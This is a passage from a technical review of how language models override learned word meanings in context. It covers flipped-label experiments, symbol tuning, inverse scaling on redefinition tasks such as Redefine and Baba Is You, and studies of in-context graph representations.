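| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 84.2 → 66.9 | 90.7 → 81.6 | 93.1 → 63.0 |
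| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 83.2 → 59.2 | 92.2 → 81.1 | 95.0 → 57.4 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 73.0 → 35.9 | 69.1 → 57.3 | 75.1 → 43.1 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 65.6 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 74.7 | 81.4 → 62.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 65.7 → 49.5 | 72.5 → 59.3 | 78.0 → 72.2 |

The average fall is 21 points for the 1B model, 10 for the 4B and 25 for the 12B. The 4B model overrode the old meanings least on every task except paraphrases, where the 12B did so least. These results contradict both a simple rule that override improves with size and Krishna Kumar's statement that size makes no difference in this range. They resemble the pattern in Wei, Lu and colleagues' data, where old meanings caused the most trouble for medium-sized models, although "medium" refers to quite different models in the two papers.

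The smallest model scored below chance on hate speech (35.9 percent) after seeing flipped labels, but it may not have learned to flip them, because it was already below chance (30.2 percent) with no examples.

### When the old meaning and the evidence both get stronger

Accuracy reflects both the influence of the examples and the influence of the old meaning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) separated the two in four Qwen3 base models. Each prompt had twelve examples from one of four simple tasks, such as telling sentences about animals from those about food. Every prompt came in two versions, one with the ordinary labels and one with the labels swapped.

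Gao and Gao measured the margin in nats by which the model preferred the answer that fitted the examples. With ordinary labels, the examples (R) and the meaning of the words (P) push the same way, so the margin is R + P. With exchanged labels they push in opposite directions, and the margin is R − P. Adding or subtracting the two margins and halving the result gives each part:

R = (ordinary + flipped) / 2

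P = (ordinary − flipped) / 2

| Model size | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, flipped labels | R: follows the examples | P: follows word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | +0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 5.40 | +0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | +1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Wei, Lu and colleagues had presumed that larger models have stronger priors, and in these models they do: the pull of word meaning grew from 1.10 to 2.85 nats. But the pull of the examples grew faster, from 1.07 to 3.90 nats, so the new meaning gradually became more probable than the old one as model size increased. In the largest model, the new meaning was nearly three times as probable. In the smallest, the two were about equally probable, so that model did not clearly favor the old meaning. The 1.7B model's small positive margin is statistically compatible with zero.

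This helps explain why interference rose with size in the base models that Wang tested with explicit definitions. A larger model can associate a word more strongly with its old meaning, and lose more margin to it, while also following the new meaning better. Whether size helps depends on whether the old association or the ability to follow the new meaning grows faster, and that may vary with the task and the type of prompt.

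Gao and Gao also looked for the cause inside the network by disabling attention heads one at a time. Removing some heads made the model favour the words' ordinary meanings more, so these heads normally suppress those meanings. Their individual effects summed to 1.7 nats in the 0.6B model and 4.0 in the 8B model, and the total rose with each increase in model size, as did the flipped-label margin. This correlation covers only four models, and summing separate removals doesn't show what would happen if all the heads were disabled together. The heads that retrieve labels from the examples also had a larger total effect in larger models, so stronger suppression of the ordinary meanings isn't the only possible explanation for the larger margin.

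The results from these four models don't suggest a sudden threshold, and other evidence also casts doubt on one. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, including some built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, got better at flipped-label tasks as the prompt gave them more examples. This shows that small models can use contrary examples, though not that they gave the flipped answer most of the time.

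*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on questions where the picture contradicts the answer that training favours. The models range from 2 to 235 billion parameters. Examples in the prompt improved accuracy, and the larger models benefited more. These questions did not reverse any labels, though, so part of the benefit may come from learning to look more carefully at the picture.

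### What training on arbitrary labels restored

Size is only one of the factors that affect how a model responds to flipped labels. Wei, Lu and colleagues found a hint of this when they gave models lists of numbers in two unrelated classes and asked for the class of a new list. The largest Codex model could handle much longer lists than the smaller Codex models. But the three PaLM models, which share their training data, performed about equally well, so something other than parameter count must have helped Codex.

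Instruction tuning made PaLM less able to override old meanings. Flan-PaLM learned unrelated labels better than PaLM, but its accuracy never fell below chance on flipped ones. In most instruction-tuning data, the labels have their normal meanings and the prompt describes the task, so a model can often get the answer right without relying much on the examples. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, Gao and Gao found that tuning multiplied the influence of both the examples and word meaning by about 2.5, so the flipped-label margin stayed small compared with either.

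Wei, Hou and colleagues tried to make models depend on the examples in the prompt in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2023). They took 22 language datasets, removed the instructions, replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of letters, and trained Flan-PaLM further on the result. A review might have the label "foo" in one prompt and "7832" in another, so a model could answer correctly only by working out what the label meant in that prompt. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with symbols not used in training.

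For the flipped-label test, Wei, Hou and colleagues reversed both the labels in the examples and the correct answers, so high accuracy means the model followed the reversed labels. The table shows the gain on that test, then accuracy before and after symbol tuning on prompts with unrelated labels and on prompts with ordinary labels. The prompts for the last two columns included instructions, and guessing would score 42.4 percent.

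| Flan-PaLM size | Flipped labels, gain in points | Unrelated labels | Ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +26.5 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 63.9 → 57.6 |
| 62B | +33.7 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 74.3 → 75.5 |
| 540B | +34.0 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 82.2 → 84.4 |

Symbol tuning greatly improved performance on flipped labels, even though its training data contained none. Practice with arbitrary labels was enough to make the models rely less on familiar labels' usual meanings. But Flan-PaLM had started far below chance, and the gains raised the average only to about chance. Wei, Hou and colleagues describe this as restoring an ability that instruction tuning had removed, since the symbol-tuned models did as well as the original PaLM models or better. On a few datasets, the symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels clearly more often than not.

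With unrelated labels, the symbol-tuned 8B model slightly outperformed the 62B model without symbol tuning, which suggests that parameter count does not set a firm limit on learning new labels. Size still mattered after symbol tuning. The 8B model lost about six points on ordinary labels while the larger models gained slightly, and Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the 8B model may have overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. Symbol tuning may therefore make a small model more flexible but weaken its grasp of ordinary meanings that it still needs. The 540B model was tuned for only a quarter as many steps as the others, so size alone does not explain the differences in gain between models.

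Training directly on a task with reversed answers works too. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "No" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "Yes" when it didn't. Prompting alone did very badly on this version. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training data included examples in the prompt. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this shows that a model can learn the reversal, but not how well a prompt can teach it.

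### Why a model that uses more features might be easier to mislead

So far, a large fall in accuracy has counted as a success, because the experimenter wanted the model to follow the flipped labels. If the wrong labels were mistakes, the same fall would be a weakness. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) take this second view in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* and offer a mathematical explanation for it.

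They analyse a network far simpler than a language model. It has a single attention layer without a softmax, and it predicts a number from a list of worked examples. Each input has several features, some of which vary a lot and some very little. The correct output is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights change from prompt to prompt. The network's size, r, is the number of independent feature directions it can use.

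Shi and colleagues prove that the best network of size r uses the r directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Suppose that these directions already contain everything the task requires. A larger network, with r′ directions, will then make larger errors on a prompt with M examples. If the network trained on long prompts, the difference is approximately:

extra error ≈ ((r′ − r) / M) × (signal + σ²)

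Here "signal" is the average squared size of the correct output, and σ² is the variance of random mistakes in the example labels. With 16 examples, a network with eight unnecessary directions has an extra error equal to half the sum of the signal and σ². Each unnecessary direction adds another way for coincidences in the examples to affect the prediction. But when a task depends on some of the less prominent features, a small network misses them, so a larger one may do better overall despite the noise.

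A second proof uses a two-layer network that must tell whether two hidden features match. Size here means the number of attention heads. The smaller network again covers only the important features, and less of the noise in the examples reaches its answer.

The theory explains random mistakes well, but it doesn't explain consistent flips. In the one-layer network, the prediction is proportional to the example labels, so reversing all of them reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the value of r. In the optimal two-layer network, the units come in mirror-image pairs whose effects on a reversed prompt cancel out, so reversing the labels leaves its prediction unchanged at every size. Neither network explains why small models would resist a complete flip while large ones follow it. To explain that, the theory would also need to include the labels' old meaning and a way for its strength to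 change with size.

Shi and colleagues support their theory with experiments on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 examples per prompt. As the share of flipped labels rose, the larger models lost more accuracy, in both base and chat versions. In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to each labelled example. In the last layer of Llama 2 13B, attention linked the label mainly to the original sentence, while in the 70B model it linked the label to both sentences. This fits the idea that larger models use more of the prompt, but the test compares only two models and measures attention, which may not show what determined the answer.

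*When Context Misleads* (2026), which reports more recent tests on Qwen3 base models, also found a drawback to size. Larger models learned better from ordinary examples but were less able to resist misleading ones, an instance of inverse scaling. Removing the misleading examples did the most to restore answers that matched reality. This is compatible with the growing influence of examples in Gao and Gao's results on the same model family, because a model that gives more weight to examples will follow them more often, whether or not the user wants it to.

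Small models can also be misled. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Five of the models chose "dog" over "cat" at most 1 percent of the time, and the sixth did so 12 percent of the time. Liu reports a stronger effect in larger models, but this is mostly because they did better with balanced labels and so had further to fall. Qwen3-8B fell from 86 percent with balanced labels to zero, and Llama-3.2-1B fell from 51 percent to zero.

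Liu also converted the intermediate vectors of Llama-3.2-1B into word probabilities. Midway through the network, these probabilities almost always favoured "dog", but the later layers reversed this. So even in a model with a billion parameters, a prompt can override an answer the model has already computed. The pattern in Liu's prompts is very easy to pick up, since the model only has to repeat a label. With flipped film reviews, it has to connect each label with a type of sentence. A small model that keeps calling good reviews "positive" may be failing to make that connection, even if its old meaning is no harder to override than a larger model's.

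## Redefinition tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger PaLM models followed flipped labels better than smaller ones. But when a prompt redefined a familiar symbol in one sentence, without examples, the larger PaLM models did worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. Later studies report inverse scaling for redefined constants, game rules and function names, though most of these tests also measure something besides the ability to override an old meaning.

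### Redefining pi as 462

The best-known case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks out of 99 submissions. Xudong Shen submitted one of the winners, Redefine, which Wu and Xiao later used to test current models. One prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model can choose "4", which fits the new meaning, or "3", which fits the old one. People who checked a sample of the questions always agreed with the intended answer.

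McKenzie and colleagues took whichever of the two answers the model rated more probable as its choice, so guessing would score 50 percent. The curves were noisy, but in every model family the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest model scored above chance in every family, while the largest scored at or below chance in more than half of them. The researchers attribute this to larger models having stronger priors about common symbols and therefore relying less on the prompt.

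By "larger", they mean models with more training compute, which can come from more parameters or from more text. The PaLM models separate the two better. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran Redefine on four sizes, with these accuracies in percent:

| PaLM size | Question alone | With one solved example | With one example that includes reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
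| 1B | 71.5 | 69.3 | 47.8 |
| 8B | 64.7 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| 62B | 56.7 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| 540B | 44.1 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

The 1B model was trained on only 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the extra text could explain the first drop. But accuracy fell another 20 points between the 8B and 540B models, which had the same training data. Instruction tuning can't explain this second drop either, since these were base models. This second drop is also consistent with Wang's finding that interference grew with size in base models.

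The "U-shaped" in the title refers to six of the eleven prize tasks, on which accuracy fell at first and then recovered in the largest PaLM model. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier distractor task. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models ignore it. For Redefine, the distractor task would be to use the symbol's common definition. But Redefine doesn't fit this account well, because accuracy hadn't recovered at 540 billion parameters, and the smallest model scored well above chance, so it wasn't guessing.

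The small model's success may have little to do with understanding the redefinition. The number 462 is in the prompt, so a model that tends to repeat recent text could answer "4" even if it knew almost nothing about π. Another prompt tells the model to view a number as text without doing any computation, and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9. A model that does the sum anyway gets 1,107 and answers 1, but a model that can't add won't make this mistake. Some of the decline may therefore come from larger models knowing more facts and arithmetic, rather than from being worse at using a definition. An equivalent of Wang's neutral words, such as an unfamiliar symbol with the value 462, would help to settle this, but the task doesn't include one.

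### Whether reasoning removes the decline

With one solved example, accuracy was about 65 percent across model sizes, mostly because the 540B model gained 21 points. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), accuracy rose with size, partly because the reasoning hurt the 1B model badly. Only the 540B model improved noticeably, by about 6 points over the plain example. The scoring also changed, because the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two, so a score near 50 percent no longer means guessing.

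*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the prize tasks, including Redefine, and varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved with more reasoning. GPT-6-astra got nearly all of the Redefine questions right, so the PaLM curve doesn't extend to the best current models. It is harder to tell why, because these models differ from PaLM in training data, tuning and use of reasoning, and probably in size. Their success doesn't show that more parameters alone would have reversed the decline.

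Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always remove inverse scaling. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases, none of them redefinition tasks, in which a larger vision-language model did worse than a smaller one. When both models reasoned step by step, the median deficit fell to zero, but the larger model still did clearly worse in 96 cases and did better in 101. Some of that improvement may be chance, because cases selected for showing a deficit often show a smaller one when retested.

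### Redefined constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) extended the π question to 15 constants, including the speed of light, Avogadro's number, the square root of 2 and zero. It also covered 16 units of measure, including the minute, the kilogram and the byte. The researchers tested 19 models and varied the difficulty of both the redefinition and the question.

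For constants, the easiest redefinition gives a value near the real one, such as 4.5 for π. The next gives a distant value, such as 500, and the hardest gives an unrealistic one, such as −10. Other prompts redefine one constant as another, so π might become the golden ratio or, in the harder version, Planck's constant. The questions also have three levels of difficulty. The easiest is to give the constant's first digit, the next is a short calculation such as π times 3, and the hardest takes several steps, such as finding the Earth's surface area. Unit redefinitions use only the three levels of new value, so a minute might have 100, 500 million or −50 seconds.

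The researchers call an answer "anchored" if it would have been correct before the redefinition. The percentages they report for constants are fractions of 15 questions, so the counts are easier to read. These are the anchored answers for the harder swaps, when the models wrote their own answers and saw no examples:

| Question | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral Large (123B) |
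|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Short calculation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Several steps | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Anchoring rose with size on the hardest questions in both families. On short calculations, it rose in the Mistral models but fell in the Llama models. When the new value was an unrealistic number, the case closest to the π = 462 prompt, Llama 405B never gave the old first digit. The evidence for inverse scaling in the Llama models therefore comes mainly from questions that take several steps.

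A model also has to know the original answer to return it. Without any redefinition, Llama 8B got 8 of the 15 hardest questions right, Llama 70B got 12 and Llama 405B got 11. Relative to those totals, the anchored answers are 3 of 8, 5 of 12 and 8 of 11. This rough correction removes most of the increase between the two smaller models, but the largest still anchors much more. On the hardest questions with swapped constants, Stringli and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.67 between a model's normal accuracy and its anchoring. They interpret it as a sign that better reasoners hold on to their prior knowledge more, but knowing the original answers probably also contributes to the correlation.

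Some anchored answers are also defensible. If someone redefines the symbol π as −10, the Earth's surface area doesn't change, and the question about it never mentions π. A model that answers about 510 million square kilometres could be ignoring the redefinition or treating it as a change of notation. Likewise, the diagonal of a square with sides 5 units long is still about 7.07 if the prompt redefines the square root of 2. This ambiguity is greatest in the hardest questions, where anchoring rose most with model size. The unit questions are clearer, because a runner's speed in metres per minute depends on how a minute is defined. Larger models anchored more on those questions too, although anchoring was lower overall.

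Including the old answer among the options made the problem worse. On multiple-choice questions at the hardest level, anchored answers rose from 3 of 15 in Llama 8B to 11 in the 70B model and 14 in the 405B. Stringli and colleagues suggest that seeing the familiar value triggers the memory of it. Chain-of-thought prompts generally didn't reduce anchoring, and letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering made only a small difference. Solved examples worked best for half the models, but across all 19 the best and worst prompting methods differed by only 16 percentage points on average.

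### Refusals and false confidence

The paper also claims that larger models are more confident in their wrong answers. The researchers inferred this from how often models declined to apply a redefinition and did not measure confidence directly. When the Llama models saw no examples and wrote their own answers, refusals made up 56 percent of the 8B model's answers that were neither correct nor anchored, compared with 39 percent for the 70B model and 1 percent for the 405B. The trend didn't hold in the Mistral family, where the share was 7 percent for the 7B model, 18 percent for Mixtral and 16 percent for Mistral Large. On multiple-choice questions, however, it fell from 13 percent for the 7B model to 2 percent for Mistral Large.

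A refusal may reflect caution or tuning that teaches a model to reject false-looking statements. Solved examples cut Llama 8B's refusals from 56 to 2 percent, which suggests that the model often refused because it didn't recognise the redefinition as a legitimate exercise. Stringli and colleagues also note that larger models gave more correct answers after redefinition. Correct and anchored answers can both increase if refusals and other errors become rarer, so a rise in anchoring doesn't by itself mean that a model has become worse at the task.

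Training data and tuning may explain some of the differences between sizes. The Mistral comparison is weaker than the Llama one because Mixtral is a mixture of experts and the three models come from different releases. The Llama models are more closely related, but the study doesn't compare their base and tuned versions.

### The same game rules in words and in code

In the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules are blocks of text on the board, and players change them by pushing the blocks. If the blocks spell "WALL IS YOU", the player controls the walls. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the game to study what they call semantic inertia, the tendency of a word's learned associations to override a rule in the prompt.

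They prepared 45 scenarios with rules such as "LAVA IS SAFE", and for each identified the move that the rules required and the move that ordinary associations suggested. They then measured the difference between the probabilities of the two:

ΔP = P(move required by the rules) − P(move suggested by the old meaning)

A model that guesses should average about zero, and a negative score means that the model tends to favor the old meaning. Each scenario had one prompt with the rules in ordinary sentences and another with the rules in code, for instance assigning the value "You" to the name "Wall".

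| Model | ΔP in words | ΔP in code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.030 | 0.091 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.172 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama-3 1B | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.157 | 0.223 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.183 | 0.290 |

Scores fell with size in all three families when the rules were in words, but rose in all three when the rules were in code. The Pythia result is the most informative about size because those models were trained on the same data in the same order. For the other two families, Xu and colleagues included both base and instruction-tuned models without reporting them separately. The drop from Llama-3 8B to 70B is also only 0.026, which could easily be noise with 45 scenarios.

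The larger Qwen3 models' scores in words stayed above zero, so on average they still favoured the required move over the old meanings, but by less than the smaller ones. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.484 in words, higher than any model scored in code, including Llama-3 70B. A model with 0.6 billion parameters seems unlikely to understand the game best. It may favour the required moves for some unrelated reason, and the study has no neutral version of the scenarios that would reveal this.

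Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary sentences activate a word's associations, while code treats the word as a variable with whatever value the program assigns, so larger models can use their better reasoning without interference from their stronger associations. This is plausible, but the name "Wall" appears in both prompts, so code doesn't remove the familiar word. Perhaps models have learned from many programs that an assignment in code settles what a name means. Or the code prompts may just state the rules more precisely. Testing both formats with invented names would help distinguish these explanations.

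The probe asks only for the next move. When models had to plan whole games, the larger Qwen model did better even in words:

| Levels solved, out of 45 | Ordinary rules | Rules that contradict old meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning in words | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, reasoning in words | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing code to choose moves | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, writing code to choose moves | 28 | 24 |

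Inverse scaling appeared on single moves but not in complete games. Playing a whole level requires finding a route and pushing blocks in the right order, and the 72B model may be better at this even if its associations are stronger. Both models failed most levels with ordinary rules when they reasoned in words, so much of the difficulty is planning. The conflict still matters for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 levels with ordinary rules and only 6 with contradictory ones when it chose its moves directly.

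Training made a large difference at a fixed model size. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 paired samples in which the same board came with contradictory rules, such as "WALL IS STOP" and "WALL IS PASS". The model had to write a different program for each, so it couldn't rely on what walls usually do. A conventional search program then used the model's code to plan the moves. The combined system solved 34 of the 45 levels with contradictory rules, while people who had watched a tutorial solved 37.

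Some of that success comes from handing the planning to a search program. But a version with the same planner and ordinary fine-tuning solved only 27 levels, so training on paired rules probably accounts for most of the other seven. That training added only two solved levels when the rules were ordinary. Like symbol tuning, this suggests that practice with changing meanings can help a small model without adding parameters.

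*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested redefinition in Python code. Each program began with a line that swapped two built-in functions, such as *len*, which measures length, and *print*, which displays text. Using 1,000 real functions from GitHub, the experiment compared the probability each model gave the original code with the probability it gave a version corrected for the swap. Every model in this test gave the original a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, the gap grew with model size, while in the CodeGen models, which specialise in code, it changed little.

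Accuracy was zero at every size, so the inverse scaling was in how strongly the models preferred the wrong answer. The larger models may also have memorised more of the original functions, which came from public code, and this would strengthen the wrong preference even if their associations for *len* or *print* were no stronger. The results still make it unlikely that code helps in *Baba Is You* simply because models treat names in code as empty labels.

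### Unfamiliar laws of physics

Redefining π changes one value, but changing a law of motion changes the answers to many questions. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three alternative systems of physics. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier objects fall faster. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value each second.

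The prompts never stated these laws. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday descriptions, such as that a block moves at full speed the instant someone starts to pull it. It then had to work out the rules, rewrite them precisely, use them to make predictions and review its own work. Each stage ran in a new session that received only the model's earlier answers. With five attempts per model, 6 of 15 attempts passed in each of the first two worlds, and none passed in Decay World.

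These pass rates exaggerate how often the models failed to override familiar physics. In the force-and-velocity world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but Zhang marked three of them as failures because the rules were redundant or badly organised. The models also had to avoid words such as "energy" and "friction", even when saying that these concepts didn't apply. Gemini's failures are better evidence of a model falling back on an old meaning, since in four of its five attempts it inferred the ordinary law that force is proportional to acceleration.

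The predictions for Decay World show a more limited kind of interference. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. Most often, the model treated energy as the thing that decays and calculated the other quantities from it. A spring's energy depends on the square of how far it swings, so if its energy fell by 1 percent a second, its swing would shrink by only about half a percent a second. A model that makes this error includes the decay but still uses a familiar equation to calculate its size. In the force-and-velocity world, none of the 45 numerical predictions had this problem. The difference may arise because the model has to apply one rule to springs, heat, rotation and orbits together in Decay World, which makes the calculation harder as well as the conflict stronger.

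The models also often failed to notice these errors. When an attempt had a mistake in the first three stages, the model's review reported no mistake in 5 of 6 cases in the force-and-velocity world, 7 of 9 in Aristotle's and 10 of 15 in Decay World.

Results are similar when models can run their own experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked 11 frontier models to find the laws of simulated worlds, and the strongest model passed only half of the worlds. Open-source models were substantially worse than commercial ones at both designing informative experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gave 12 models no research question and did not tell them that the laws had changed. The models could handle objects and build tools, but only one made any discoveries.

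These physics tests don't compare different sizes of the same model, so they can't show inverse scaling. They also require more than Redefine does, because a model has to notice that a law differs and work out the new law before applying it. A model could fail at either step even if it would follow the new law when given it in the prompt.

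## How evidence for a new meaning accumulates with more examples

Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones when a prompt gave many examples with flipped labels, but worse when it redefined a symbol in a single sentence. Those experiments differ in several ways, including how much evidence the prompt contained. A model that keeps using the old meaning after one example might adopt the new one after twenty. To see how this change happens, experimenters have to test the same model with increasing numbers of examples.

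### Familiar words on a new map

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, with a task they call graph tracing. They placed 16 ordinary words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk started at one word and kept moving to a word directly above, below, left or right. The prompt was the list of words the walk visited, without explanation.

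A model that has learned the grid's layout should predict a neighbour of the latest word. Accuracy here is the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours. If "car" sits between "apple" and "bird" at one end of the grid, accuracy after "car" is the sum of the probabilities of those two words.

The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, the main model, rose slowly at first and then much faster once the prompt passed a certain length. Larger grids delayed the fast rise, and the delay followed a power law in the number of words.

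Park and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vector for each word over the word's recent appearances, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differed most. After 1,400 words of the walk, a plot of the averages along the top two directions looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

Another version put ten foods on a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26, they were on opposite sides of the ring, as the prompt had placed them.

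To measure how well the vectors fit a layout, the researchers used a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model first forms the map and then uses it to predict.

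Results were similar in Llama-3.2-1B and in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so even a model with a billion parameters can reorganise its vectors in this way.

### Weekdays in a new order

Weekdays have an established order that a new arrangement can contradict, unlike the grid words "apple" and "sand". Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a ring that gave each day new neighbours, then showed Llama-3.1-8B random pairs of neighbours from it. The two strongest directions in the model's vectors still reflected the calendar order, while the new order appeared in the third and fourth directions.

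The model's predictions changed more completely than its vectors did. At first, the predictions followed the calendar order. This tendency dropped sharply after a few examples, then faded slowly as the new order replaced it.

So a model can override an old meaning without erasing it. The old order seems to have lost most of its influence before the new one gained much. GPT-3 may have stopped at a similar stage when flipped labels lowered its accuracy to chance but no further.

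### Copying pairs or learning a map

A model could do well at graph tracing by repeating earlier moves, without learning a map of the graph. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" must be a neighbour of "apple", so repeating that move is always valid. Two kinds of attention head can produce this behaviour together. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the next position, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word last time. Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that this mechanism accounts for most of what Park and colleagues saw.

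Arditi repeated the grid experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, which reached about 90 percent accuracy after roughly 1,000 words, and then switched off some of its 1,024 attention heads:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 90% |
| 32 chosen at random | about 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 30% |

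Switching off the top 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy, but the picture of the grid remained, so the picture alone isn't enough for good predictions. Switching off the previous-token heads did disrupt it. Arditi suggests this is because the previous word in a walk is always a neighbour, so heads that mix it into the current word's vector pull neighbours' vectors together. Arditi took 16 random vectors, added to each the average of its neighbours on a grid, and plotted the result. The grid appeared after this single step, with no language model involved.

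Arditi acknowledges that this explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many words, even though previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out copying by comparing Llama's accuracy with that of a model that remembers a word's neighbours perfectly after the word has appeared once or twice. The two accuracy curves didn't match, but that only rules out perfect copying. Real attention heads may need several repetitions before they copy reliably.

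They also tested whether the map affects predictions by changing the latest word's vector along the two strongest directions so that it matched a different word's position on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the change. The directions therefore have some influence on predictions, but they may also help to identify the current word, in which case the change could simply make the induction heads look up the wrong word.

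Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and map learning both happen. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a mixture of walks on a grid and on a ring. When the two layouts used the same 16 words and each supplied half the text, both layouts were visible in the model's vectors along separate directions, whereas the researchers expected copying alone to produce a single blend.

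They also copied the vector at the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt. In late layers, this moved the predictions almost entirely to grid neighbours, including word pairs that had never appeared together in the ring prompt. Those pairs could appear in the grid prompt, however, so by a late layer the vector may already have contained a copied answer. The result therefore doesn't establish that the vector represented the whole grid.

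A better test added a single vector, the average difference between grid and ring prompts, on new prompts. This produced 45 percent of the full change in preference, while random vectors had almost no effect. The model seems to at least partly represent which layout a prompt uses, although Arditi's results suggest that most of its accuracy comes from copying.

### Structure that models encode but do not use

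A model that has learned a new arrangement of words should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using instruction-tuned Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo-2-13B. The words were arranged in grids and lines, each with 16 or 25 words.

The first test changed the task only slightly. In one condition, the walk was in the model's own unfinished reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to start a reply and give the next word. The models usually gave a valid word in the first condition but struggled in the second. Their vectors matched the layout about equally well in both, and if anything slightly better in the second.

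The second test followed the walk with a few worked examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two places below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. A word and the one two places below it are never next to each other in the walk, so the model can't get the answer by copying a pair.

On the 16-word grid, the models got about 40 percent right with both the two-step rule and an easier one-step rule. This is poor for the one-step rule, because guessing any word that had appeared next to the given one would score 33 percent on the grid and over 50 percent on lines. The same guess always fails for the two-step rule, so 40 percent there suggests that the models made some use of the layout. They mostly did worse on the other layouts.

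Some of the models scored above 75 percent on the 16-word grid when Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did showing the models several completed versions of the task first. One possible reason is that the vectors for words in the worked examples reflected the layout less faithfully than the vectors for the same words in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call the learned structure largely "inert", meaning that it is present but doesn't affect the answer.

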